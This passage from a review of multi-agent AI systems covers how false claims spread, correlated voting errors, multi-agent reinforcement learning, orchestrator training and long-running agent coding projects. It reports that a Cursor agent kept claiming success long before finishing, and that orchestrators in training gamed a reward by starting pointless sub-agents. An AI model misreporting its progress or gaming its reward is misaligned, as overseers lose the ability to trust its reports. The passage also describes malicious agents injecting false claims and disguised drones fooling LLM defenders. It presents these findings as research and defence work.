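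Peers have no such barrier. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their data, each neighbour that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on in each round, so an agent with m such neighbours accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^m. They estimated β at 0.37 for the network in which all agents exchange messages. An agent in that network has a 37% chance per round of accepting the claim if one neighbour holds it, and a 75% chance if three do. The estimated chance that an agent later dropped the claim was at most 2.5% per round in every type of network.

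In tests of six systems, a false claim eventually reached every agent in five of them, including some with an agent assigned to review the work. Filtering the messages worked better, keeping the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The filter compared each claim with those already confirmed and, depending on its settings, looked for outside evidence before passing the claim on. It left the links between agents unchanged, but the agents all depend on the filter working.

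*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that both false claims and true evidence spread further from well-connected agents than from those at the edge. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) simulated social networks of more than a hundred agents and found that a rumour reached from 0% to 83% of them, depending on the network, the agents' personalities and how they passed it on.

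False members can also prevent a decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) added one to four of them to a group of eight honest agents. The group seldom agreed on an invalid value, but it often failed to agree at all. Groups without false members often ran out of time too, and larger groups did worse.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) seems to contradict these results. Honest agents often kept the right answer to school mathematics problems even when six of the seven agents in a network were malicious and held important positions. Lamport and colleagues' bound allows only two faulty members in a group of seven. But their theorem concerns information that a receiver cannot check, such as which order a commander sent, whereas an agent can solve a mathematics problem again. The false claim in Xie and colleagues' study was an outdated notice that a data source had moved,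 which is much harder to check from inside a conversation. Teams are therefore probably most vulnerable to false reports about things that only one member can see.

Telling agents to check each other's work helps a great deal when they are able to check it. In one of Huang and colleagues' chains, a faulty programmer reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work raised the score to 70.7, adding an inspector that reviewed all messages raised it to 74.4, and doing both raised it to 75.0. A chain can thus recover nearly all its loss without becoming a hierarchy, although the inspector ran on the same model as the other agents and could miss the same errors.

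### Votes among agents that share errors

A majority vote protects a team well if its members make independent mistakes. Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as the team grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, no matter how many agents vote.

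The same formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent voters that the team is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6.

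*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates accuracy from this number when there are two possible answers. If each agent is right 70% of the time, nine independent agents reach about 90% by majority vote. With Kohli's correlation, nine agents reach about 74%, and adding more agents cannot raise accuracy above about 76%.

Kohli's nine models behaved much like this. Individually they averaged about 68%, the best scored 71.8%, and their majority vote scored 72.0%. The vote would have scored about 94% if the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected with independent errors. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A vote is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but it adds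 far less than one would expect from the number of voters.

The same problem appears in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was over 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

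*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as more copies of one model vote, the result converges on the model's most common answer to each question. Voting therefore removes random errors but makes a consistent error more likely. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a large vote is almost always wrong. If the wrong answers are instead scattered, with none above 10%, a large vote is almost always right.

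In Ullah and colleagues' game, such a mistake affected both central and distributed control. In a small additional test with five starting positions, the defenders' models also received pictures of the objects they detected. When the pictures showed intruders as bird-like drones, GPT-6.1 Sol left them without a pursuer in 61% of its decisions as commander and dropped them from pursuit in 59% of its answers in the auction team. The auction could not correct this because all the defenders used the same model. The commander team destroyed 2 of 20 intruders, down from 14 before the disguise, and the auction team destroyed 4, down from 20. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions warning that some intruders might look like birds, each team destroyed 14. The warning helped little in teams that used the low-cost model.

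## Experiments on learning and discovery

In the drone game, the researchers improved the teams by adding a warning to their instructions. Machines can also improve through practice. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. This is harder for a team because each machine's partners are also changing their behaviour.

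### Learning beside other learners

Suppose robots A and B keep meeting at a one-lane aisle. The team earns 10 points if exactly one of them goes and nothing otherwise. While B waits 80% of the time, A earns an average of 8 points for the team by going and 2 by waiting, so A learns to go. But A usually waited in their early meetings, so B learns to go too. Once B goes 80% of the time, A earns an average of only 2 points by going, so A's earlier experience is now misleading even though the aisle hasn't changed.

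In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) note that separate learners of this kind may never settle on good behaviour, even with unlimited practice. A central learner that chooses all the actions avoids this problem, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large as the team grows, as in route planning.

Central training with separate action is a compromise between central and distributed control. During training, usually in simulation, a central program with information about the whole situation helps all the robots learn. The designer then removes this program, and each robot acts on its own observations.

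In QMIX, robot i learns a value Qᵢ for each of its possible actions, based only on its own observations. A central mixing function f combines these into a value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every robot i.

Here, s is the full state. Training adjusts f and all the Qᵢ together until Q_team predicts the rewards the team receives. The condition on the right means that raising one robot's value never lowers the team's. Each robot can therefore pick the action with its own highest value, and together these actions also have the highest team value. The robots no longer need f after training.

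An earlier method added the values up. Rashid and colleagues use a small game to show what this loses. One agent first chooses between a safe option, worth 7 whatever happens next, and a risky one. If it chooses the risky option, each agent then picks A or B.

| Picks under the risky option | Actual reward | Closest fit by adding two separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0 | −1.5 |
| One A, one B | 1 | 2.5 |
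| Both B | 8 | 6.5 |

Summing the agents' individual values put the best outcome at 6.5 instead of 8, so agents trained this way chose the option that guaranteed 7. Agents trained with QMIX learned the correct values and got 8.

However, QMIX cannot represent the aisle example exactly. A's best action is to go if B waits and to wait if B goes, so no single ranking of A's actions is right in both cases. QMIX has the same problem whenever a unit's best action depends on what another unit does at the same moment.

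Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with three to nine units on each side and one learner per unit. Learners trained separately did not win consistently on any of the six maps, and QMIX did best overall. On the two maps with the most varied units, the method that adds values did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy, although that rule had a full view of the map.

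### How much the central teacher helps

Later experiments found much smaller benefits. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) used PPO, a common learning method that changes behaviour in small steps. Each unit has a rule for choosing actions and a critic, a function V that predicts the reward still to come. If an action leads to more reward than V predicted, the unit becomes more likely to repeat it. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the unit will not have later. V receives information about the whole situation in MAPPO, but only the unit's own observations in independent PPO.

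The table gives median win rates on some of the harder StarCraft maps.

| Battle | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |

MAPPO and independent PPO were within four percentage points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was the largest battle, with 27 marines. Independent PPO also beat QMIX on most maps, so the separate learners in the earlier experiment failed partly because of their learning method.

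The central critic helped more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, independent PPO scored 24.0 out of 25 and MAPPO scored 23.9. With five players, independent PPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO scored 23.0.

The word "independent" is slightly misleading in these tests. In StarCraft, Yu and colleagues trained one network for all the units, so every unit benefited from the others' experience. A fleet that learned without a central computer would have to share that experience by radio or do without it.

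A central critic can also make learning worse. Suppose a robot at a blind corner sees the same thing whether or not another robot is coming. A central critic gives a different prediction in each case, but the robot has to use the same rule for both, so the difference adds noise to its learning. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that central critics make the robots' updates more variable, assuming the critics have finished learning. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a critic that receives only the true state, without the robots' past observations, can push learning in a wrong direction.

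Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed in the way this theory would suggest. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), MAPPO scored 1.92 and independent PPO scored −23.19. But independent PPO did better in three scenarios of *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator. Cardei, Landers and Doryab found both outcomes in *Coordination Matters* (2026). MAPPO did better when three agents with limited views had to gather food together. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, independent PPO averaged 2.7 deliveries in 500 steps, while MAPPO averaged 0.12 and its robots rarely got in each other's way because they did so little.

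Methods with similar task scores can also differ in how well they coordinate. In another of Cardei and colleagues' simulations, agents chose tasks from a shared list, and those that lost a conflict over a task sat idle for a step. Among 121 pairs of methods whose scores differed by at most 1%, 31 differed at least twofold in the number of conflicts. A penalty for losing a conflict reduced the conflict rate by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, but changed task scores by less than 0.4%. The wasted steps would still matter to a buyer who pays for batteries or computing.

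The best central plan is usually too hard to compute, so these comparisons don't measure how far the trained teams fall short of it. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem small enough to compute a nearly optimal central plan. Four agents each inspect and repair one part of a machine. When the machine needed all four parts, the agents' results were on average 0.3% worse than the central plan's. When any one working part was enough, they were on average 10.3% worse, and those of the best method were 6.3% worse.

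The reason is similar to the problem in the aisle. When every part is essential, an agent can decide on a repair almost without considering what the other agents do. When one part is enough, a repair may be wasteful if another agent is making one at the same time, but skipping it may be disastrous if nobody is. Spare parts therefore make a machine more robust but harder to coordinate maintenance for. The agents still did better than carefully tuned maintenance rules. The 10.3% includes the unavoidable loss from acting separately and any loss from failing to learn the best separate rules. Better learning methods could reduce only the latter.

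### Training an orchestrator

Language-model teams can learn in the opposite way, by training only the central controller, or orchestrator. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can create helpers, called sub-agents, to work on parts of a task in parallel. While the orchestrator trained, the sub-agents ran on earlier, fixed versions of the model. A team can fail when most sub-agents did well, or succeed when some made mistakes, so the final result is a poor guide to which sub-agent should change. Keeping the sub-agents fixed avoids this problem and gives the orchestrator the same partners throughout its training.

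The orchestrator's reward for each task was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because orchestrators in training tended to fall back on doing everything themselves. An orchestrator could earn that reward by starting many pointless sub-agents, so the second term rewards sub-tasks that sub-agents finish. The last term rewards the quality of the result. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrank to zero during training, which left only the reward for quality.

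The Kimi Team also limited the time a task could take, measured as the orchestrator's own steps plus the steps of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. For example, if the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the count is 21. Dividing the same work into three parts of 10 steps lowers the count to 11. Adding sub-agents therefore helps only if it shortens the longest part.

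| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and it saved the most time at the highest target scores.

A single agent that discarded its history when its memory filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, which cuts the team's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the team's benefit there seems to come from managing memory. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and returns only the relevant results, so the orchestrator's memory fills up more slowly. Moonshot designed its own test to reward parallel work, so a large gain on that test is less surprising. The time limit counts only the slowest sub-agent in each group,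 so a faster team may still use more computing in total.

These results also combine the effect of having a team with the effect of training its orchestrator. Separating the two would require scores for the same model directing sub-agents before this training. The Kimi Team does report that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that, of the industrial systems it surveyed, only K2.5 had a developer that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. It lists K2.5's limit as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, the successor trained by the same method. More sub-agents do not always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speedup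 was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer.

### When sharing ends the search too early

A team may also have to find something nobody knows in advance, such as a better warehouse layout. Sharing ideas spreads the good ones, but it can lead everyone to work on the same mediocre one.

Suppose twenty machines each start from a random layout and improve it step by step until no small change helps. One search in ten ends at an excellent layout scoring 100, and the rest end at mediocre ones scoring 70. If all twenty start by copying the same layout, they are in effect making a single search.

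| When the machines copy | Chance of finding an excellent layout | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 10% | 73 |
| At the start, within five separate groups | 41% | 73 |
| Never | 88% | 73 |
| Within five groups at the start, then all at the end | 41% | 82 |
| Only at the end | 88% | 96 |

Searching separately raises the chance that one machine succeeds, and copying afterwards lets the others benefit. The example understates the benefits of early copying, because machines would copy the best starting layout they could see rather than a random one, and several machines working on the same layout might improve it faster. If time is short, early copying may well be better.

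David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this trade-off in 2007. Their agents copied a better solution if a neighbour had one, and otherwise tried small changes to their own. When every agent could see every other, good solutions spread quickly and the group did well at first. In the long run, agents that could see only a few neighbours found better solutions, because different parts of the network worked on different ideas for longer.

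Winter Mason and Duncan Watts later got the opposite result with people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for the best spot on a map while seeing some of the other players' results. Groups did better in networks where information could spread quickly, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow networks. Players who shared results also did better on average than players who searched alone.

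One difference is that people can decide for themselves when to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) reproduces both results in simulation by changing only how agents learn from each other. Slow networks are better if agents copy the most successful agent they can see. Fast networks are better if agents follow the most common solution among the others, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* explains. Several agents must then adopt a solution before others follow, so a single lucky find doesn't take over the group.

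Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, point to another difference, between copying answers and helping each other search. Each of their 16 simulated agents can see nearby solutions and some more distant ones that match its own skill. An agent that copies moves to its best neighbour's solution. An agent that collaborates keeps its current solution and asks its neighbours which further steps they can see from there.

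When agents only copied, a line in which each agent had at most two neighbours did better than a network linking all pairs, but it did worse when they only collaborated. On difficult problems, copying raised the average solution quality but made the group's best solution worse than if the agents had never communicated. A small amount of copying was enough for every agent to eventually reach the best solution. Collaborating first and copying later in a fully linked network combined the advantages, much like the last row of the table above.

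The model understates how hard it is for real machines to collaborate. An agent in the fully linked network gets advice from fifteen others in one step, with no added time or messages, while an agent in the line gets advice from two at most. For language-model agents, reading fifteen suggestions uses tokens and memory, so the best number of links is probably lower than in the model.

Not all experiments with people agree with Mason and Watts either. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models. Groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions. This is consistent with Lazer and Friedman's simulation, where participants also adopted a new solution only if it was better than their current one. In both experiments with people, the researchers chose the problem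 and how to score it, and participants chose where to search. None of the networks had a leader, so these studies examine how widely to share results and provide little evidence about central control.

### Separate populations and automated research

Machine learners can also benefit from alternating between separate work and sharing. In 2022, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of reinforcement learners play a game about combining items into new ones while sharing experience through different networks. In games with many possible combinations and tempting dead ends, the most inventive groups had links that changed over time, so that agents worked in small groups and occasionally met others. Sharing helped less when only one clear path led to new items. The diversity of experience, measured both for each agent and for the whole group, helped explain which networks did well.

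FunSearch, an evolutionary program search system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model to write new versions of the best programs found so far. A person supplies the problem and a scoring program. The system keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, and bases each new version on programs from one island. At regular intervals, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

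A single population would soon fill with relatives of whichever program took an early lead. Dividing the programs into islands delays this, and restarting the worst islands keeps the system from spending too long on poor ideas. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, where the previous record was 496. This record alone does not show how much the islands contributed, because the system also needed the language model and the scoring program.

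The islands still depend on a central program that scores every candidate program and decides which islands to restart. Its control is narrow, since it evaluates candidates only by their scores and does not direct how the language model solves the problem. This works because the central program can check an answer in seconds. If each test took a month in a laboratory, someone would have to choose which ideas to test, and that choice would have much more influence on what the group could discover.

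In 2025, Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor built AgentRxiv, an archive where teams of language-model research agents post papers and read those of other teams. The researchers asked the teams to devise better ways of prompting a model to solve a 500-problem mathematics test. The model initially scored 70.2%. A single team that could read its own earlier papers raised the score to 78.2%, and three teams sharing an archive raised it to 79.8%.

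The difference between one team and three is only eight problems, and three teams also did more research in total, so this is weak evidence that sharing between teams improves the final result. Three teams working at the same time can, however, reach a given score sooner. All the agents worked towards the same benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could find worthwhile questions for themselves.

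People have organised research in a similar way. Akçakır and colleagues recount that in 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of his blog to find a new kind of proof for a known theorem. They found one after six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments. Gowers chose the goal, and contributors chose their own methods. Anyone with enough training could check the proof. Teams using AgentRxiv can likewise guard against false findings by running a published method on the test problems before building on it.

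## Reports from long-running AI agent projects

Since 2025, AI companies have run teams of agents for days or weeks on single large projects and described how they organised the work. The accounts come from the people who built the systems, usually at companies that sell the models or tools involved. They are most useful when they describe designs that failed, because engineers rarely read about those.

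### Equal agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, wanted agents to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that a single agent lost track of the job and kept claiming success long before it had finished. Cursor then tried a team of agents with equal roles. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice there. To keep two agents from taking the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it.

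*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that twenty agents using a lock on a shared file got about as much done as two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it.

Cursor next removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but their changes failed if another agent had altered the file since they last read it. This was more reliable than the lock, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. They worked for long periods without progress because no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. A rule that gave hard tasks a higher value might have helped, as the written formula did for scouting in the drone game, but Lin doesn't report trying one.

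### Planners and workers

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers and was responsible for the result, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the next round.

To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously, and dropped the judge. That agent had to plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was done. It sometimes went idle, did the work itself, or declared the job finished too early. Lin concludes that it had too many roles at once.

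Cursor kept a hierarchical design. A root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a sub-planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers. It then reports its changes, concerns and findings to the planner that requested the task. Planners can therefore revise their plans without waiting for all the agents to finish.

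Cursor's system at first also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, so an integrator handling them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Adding workers would have lengthened the queue. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor removed the integrator.

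Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused a similar problem. One small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would then try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. Removing these checks made the team faster, but the code may be broken at any given moment.

The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. They produced a working prototype, but Lin later wrote that it fell far short of polished software.

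### Rebuilding a database

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares this system with a new version. The agents had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor then ran millions of test queries, which it had not told the agents about, and measured the share that each database answered correctly.

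The new version still has planners and workers, but deals with conflicts differently:

- A neutral agent resolves clashes between changes. Workers had tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.
- Planners record design decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any contradictions.
- Workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.
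- Several reviewers check the work, each with different information or a different model.

The neutral agent does part of the old integrator's job, but it handles only conflicting changes, so the others don't have to queue.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly by the four-hour limit, all model combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Commits in the first two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
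| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the finished database engine, Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |

All the new runs eventually passed the whole test. The old system also passed it when Fable 5 was the planner, but with more than six times as much code.

The number of commits is a poor measure of progress, since the old system made about seventy times as many as the new one and did worse. Lin attributes most of the old system's commits to agents getting in each other's way. The new system can reach about 1,000 commits per second, compared with 1,000 per hour for the browser, but this mainly reflects the capacity of the new version-control software Cursor wrote for it.

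The price depended mostly on the workers. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, including $9,373 for workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for workers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Composer 2.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, so the success of these cheaper workers does not seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that strong workers can matter more than a strong orchestrator.

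This is the closest any of these reports comes to a controlled comparison, since the models, task and time limit stayed the same. But Cursor changed many parts of the system at once and reports only one run of each combination, so it is unclear which change helped most. Both versions were also hierarchies, so the result is weak evidence about how central and distributed control compare.

### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

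A month after Cursor's first report, Anthropic published an account of a team with no agent in charge. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor.

The agents coordinated through a shared repository, which held the code, their notes and a folder of current tasks. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged its work with the others' changes and removed its claim. A new session with an empty memory then replaced it.

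Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines, at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produced, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

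Claims probably worked better here than at Cursor because each one covered a single task, so an agent that kept a claim too long delayed only that task. At Cursor, an agent that kept the lock too long delayed all the other agents.

The tests also did much of what an orchestrator would have done. Each failing test was a small, separate job, and an agent could rerun the test to check its solution. The agents chose their own tasks, but Carlini decided what counted as progress by choosing and improving the tests, which took most of the effort. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

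This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because the only test now was whether the whole kernel worked. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no faster than a single agent.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to divide the work. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, GCC recompiled some of those files to narrow the search.

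Suppose the new compiler miscompiles 10 of a kernel's 1,000 files. A kernel built entirely with it always fails. If each agent uses it for only 50 random files, about 40% of the kernels fail, and in about four-fifths of those failures only one of the 50 files is miscompiled. If two agents each find one such file, there is a one-in-ten chance that they found the same one. In practice, some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

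### Why the projects are hard to compare

Cursor's equal agents made little progress on a browser, while Carlini's built a compiler. The two teams had different models, tasks, tests and instructions, so we can't conclude that locking a task file was Cursor's only mistake, or that a compiler team needs no orchestrator. Cursor had also switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models after its early attempts with one agent. Lin writes that the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran them.

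The reports show that both designs can produce large, mostly working programs, and they describe failures that other engineers can look for. Some of these failures, such as overwritten files, also appeared in Mieczkowski and colleagues' controlled tests. But the reports don't show whether Carlini's agents would have finished sooner with a planner. Finding out would require having the same agents build the same compiler several times with a planner and several times without one.

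The tasks were also unusually easy to check. The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that existing test suites would make a browser much easier for AI to build. A team designing a new product has no such tests for dividing the work or settling disagreements.

### Agents working on a proof

Proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, are even easier to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic described how dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others, so that agents could find the next statement to prove and reuse finished results. The proof took 11 days and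 about six billion output tokens.

Two months later, 1,000 agents produced a new version in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). They used a shared database instead of Prove2Me. One agent led the others and set up the database's tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work.

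The leader decided where to concentrate the team, and the helpers settled most of the details. The leader first divided 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After the agents had proved three, it postponed 47 of the harder statements and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. Later, the helpers increasingly created and claimed their own subtasks without waiting for orders. When little was left except the hardest statement, the leader assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks.

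The second run was much faster, but its organisation wasn't necessarily better. It had far more agents and a different model, as well as definitions and 47 proved results from the first run.

### A lead agent or a single agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) also offers evidence for using an orchestrator. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of the question to subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and a separate agent adds citations. On an internal test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. For example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

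The team also used far more computing. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents use about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more text.

Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. When three subagents were researching the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while the other two both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic told the lead agent to give each subagent a clear goal and limits, and to use more subagents only for harder questions. The lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch.

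*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published one day before Anthropic's post, argued for using a single agent. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He gives the example of two agents copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent makes the background and the other makes the bird. If each knows only its own part, the first may produce scenery that belongs in Super Mario. Giving both agents the full history of the task prevents this misunderstanding, but their styles may still clash, because every action involves small unwritten decisions and neither agent can see what the other is doing.

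A single agent avoids such clashes because it can see all its earlier decisions. On long jobs its memory fills up, so Yan suggests using a second model to summarise the history, but concedes this is hard to do well.

The two posts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because subagents that only search cannot overwrite each other's work. Anthropic also considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents at the time.

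### Changes since 2025

Cognition has since moved towards teams. In March 2026, it introduced a version of Devin that coordinates other Devins, because a single agent loses focus as its history grows. A month later, Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that teams work best when only one agent writes code at a time and the others contribute advice. Devin's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best without the history of the agent that wrote the code, which is an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Yan still calls swarms of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

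Anthropic considers a single agent enough for most work, but has used very large teams of agents for exceptional projects. In January 2026, Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* advised developers to start with a single agent. It reported that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for the same task and often take longer. Some developers had spent months building a team, then found that a single agent with better instructions worked as well.

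For developers who need a team of agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator. If a single point of failure is unacceptable, it suggests a shared database instead, since the other agents can continue if one stops. But if the database runs on one machine, that machine is a single point of failure.

In October, Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. The following month, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that more than 1,000 of Anthropic's agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days.

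## Outages and operating experience in deployed fleets

The companies behind the agent projects chose what to publish about them, but when a fleet fails on public streets, police, fire services and regulators also keep records. Two fleets of robotaxis (driverless taxis), one in San Francisco and one in Wuhan, had mass stoppages within four months of each other.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

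On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars drive themselves but can ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go on, and they wait until someone answers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some asked for confirmation first. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gives a timeline. Some lights were out by noon, and the cars had few problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed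 them the next day, except where the power was still out. A spokesperson also blamed weak local connections for some of the delay, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

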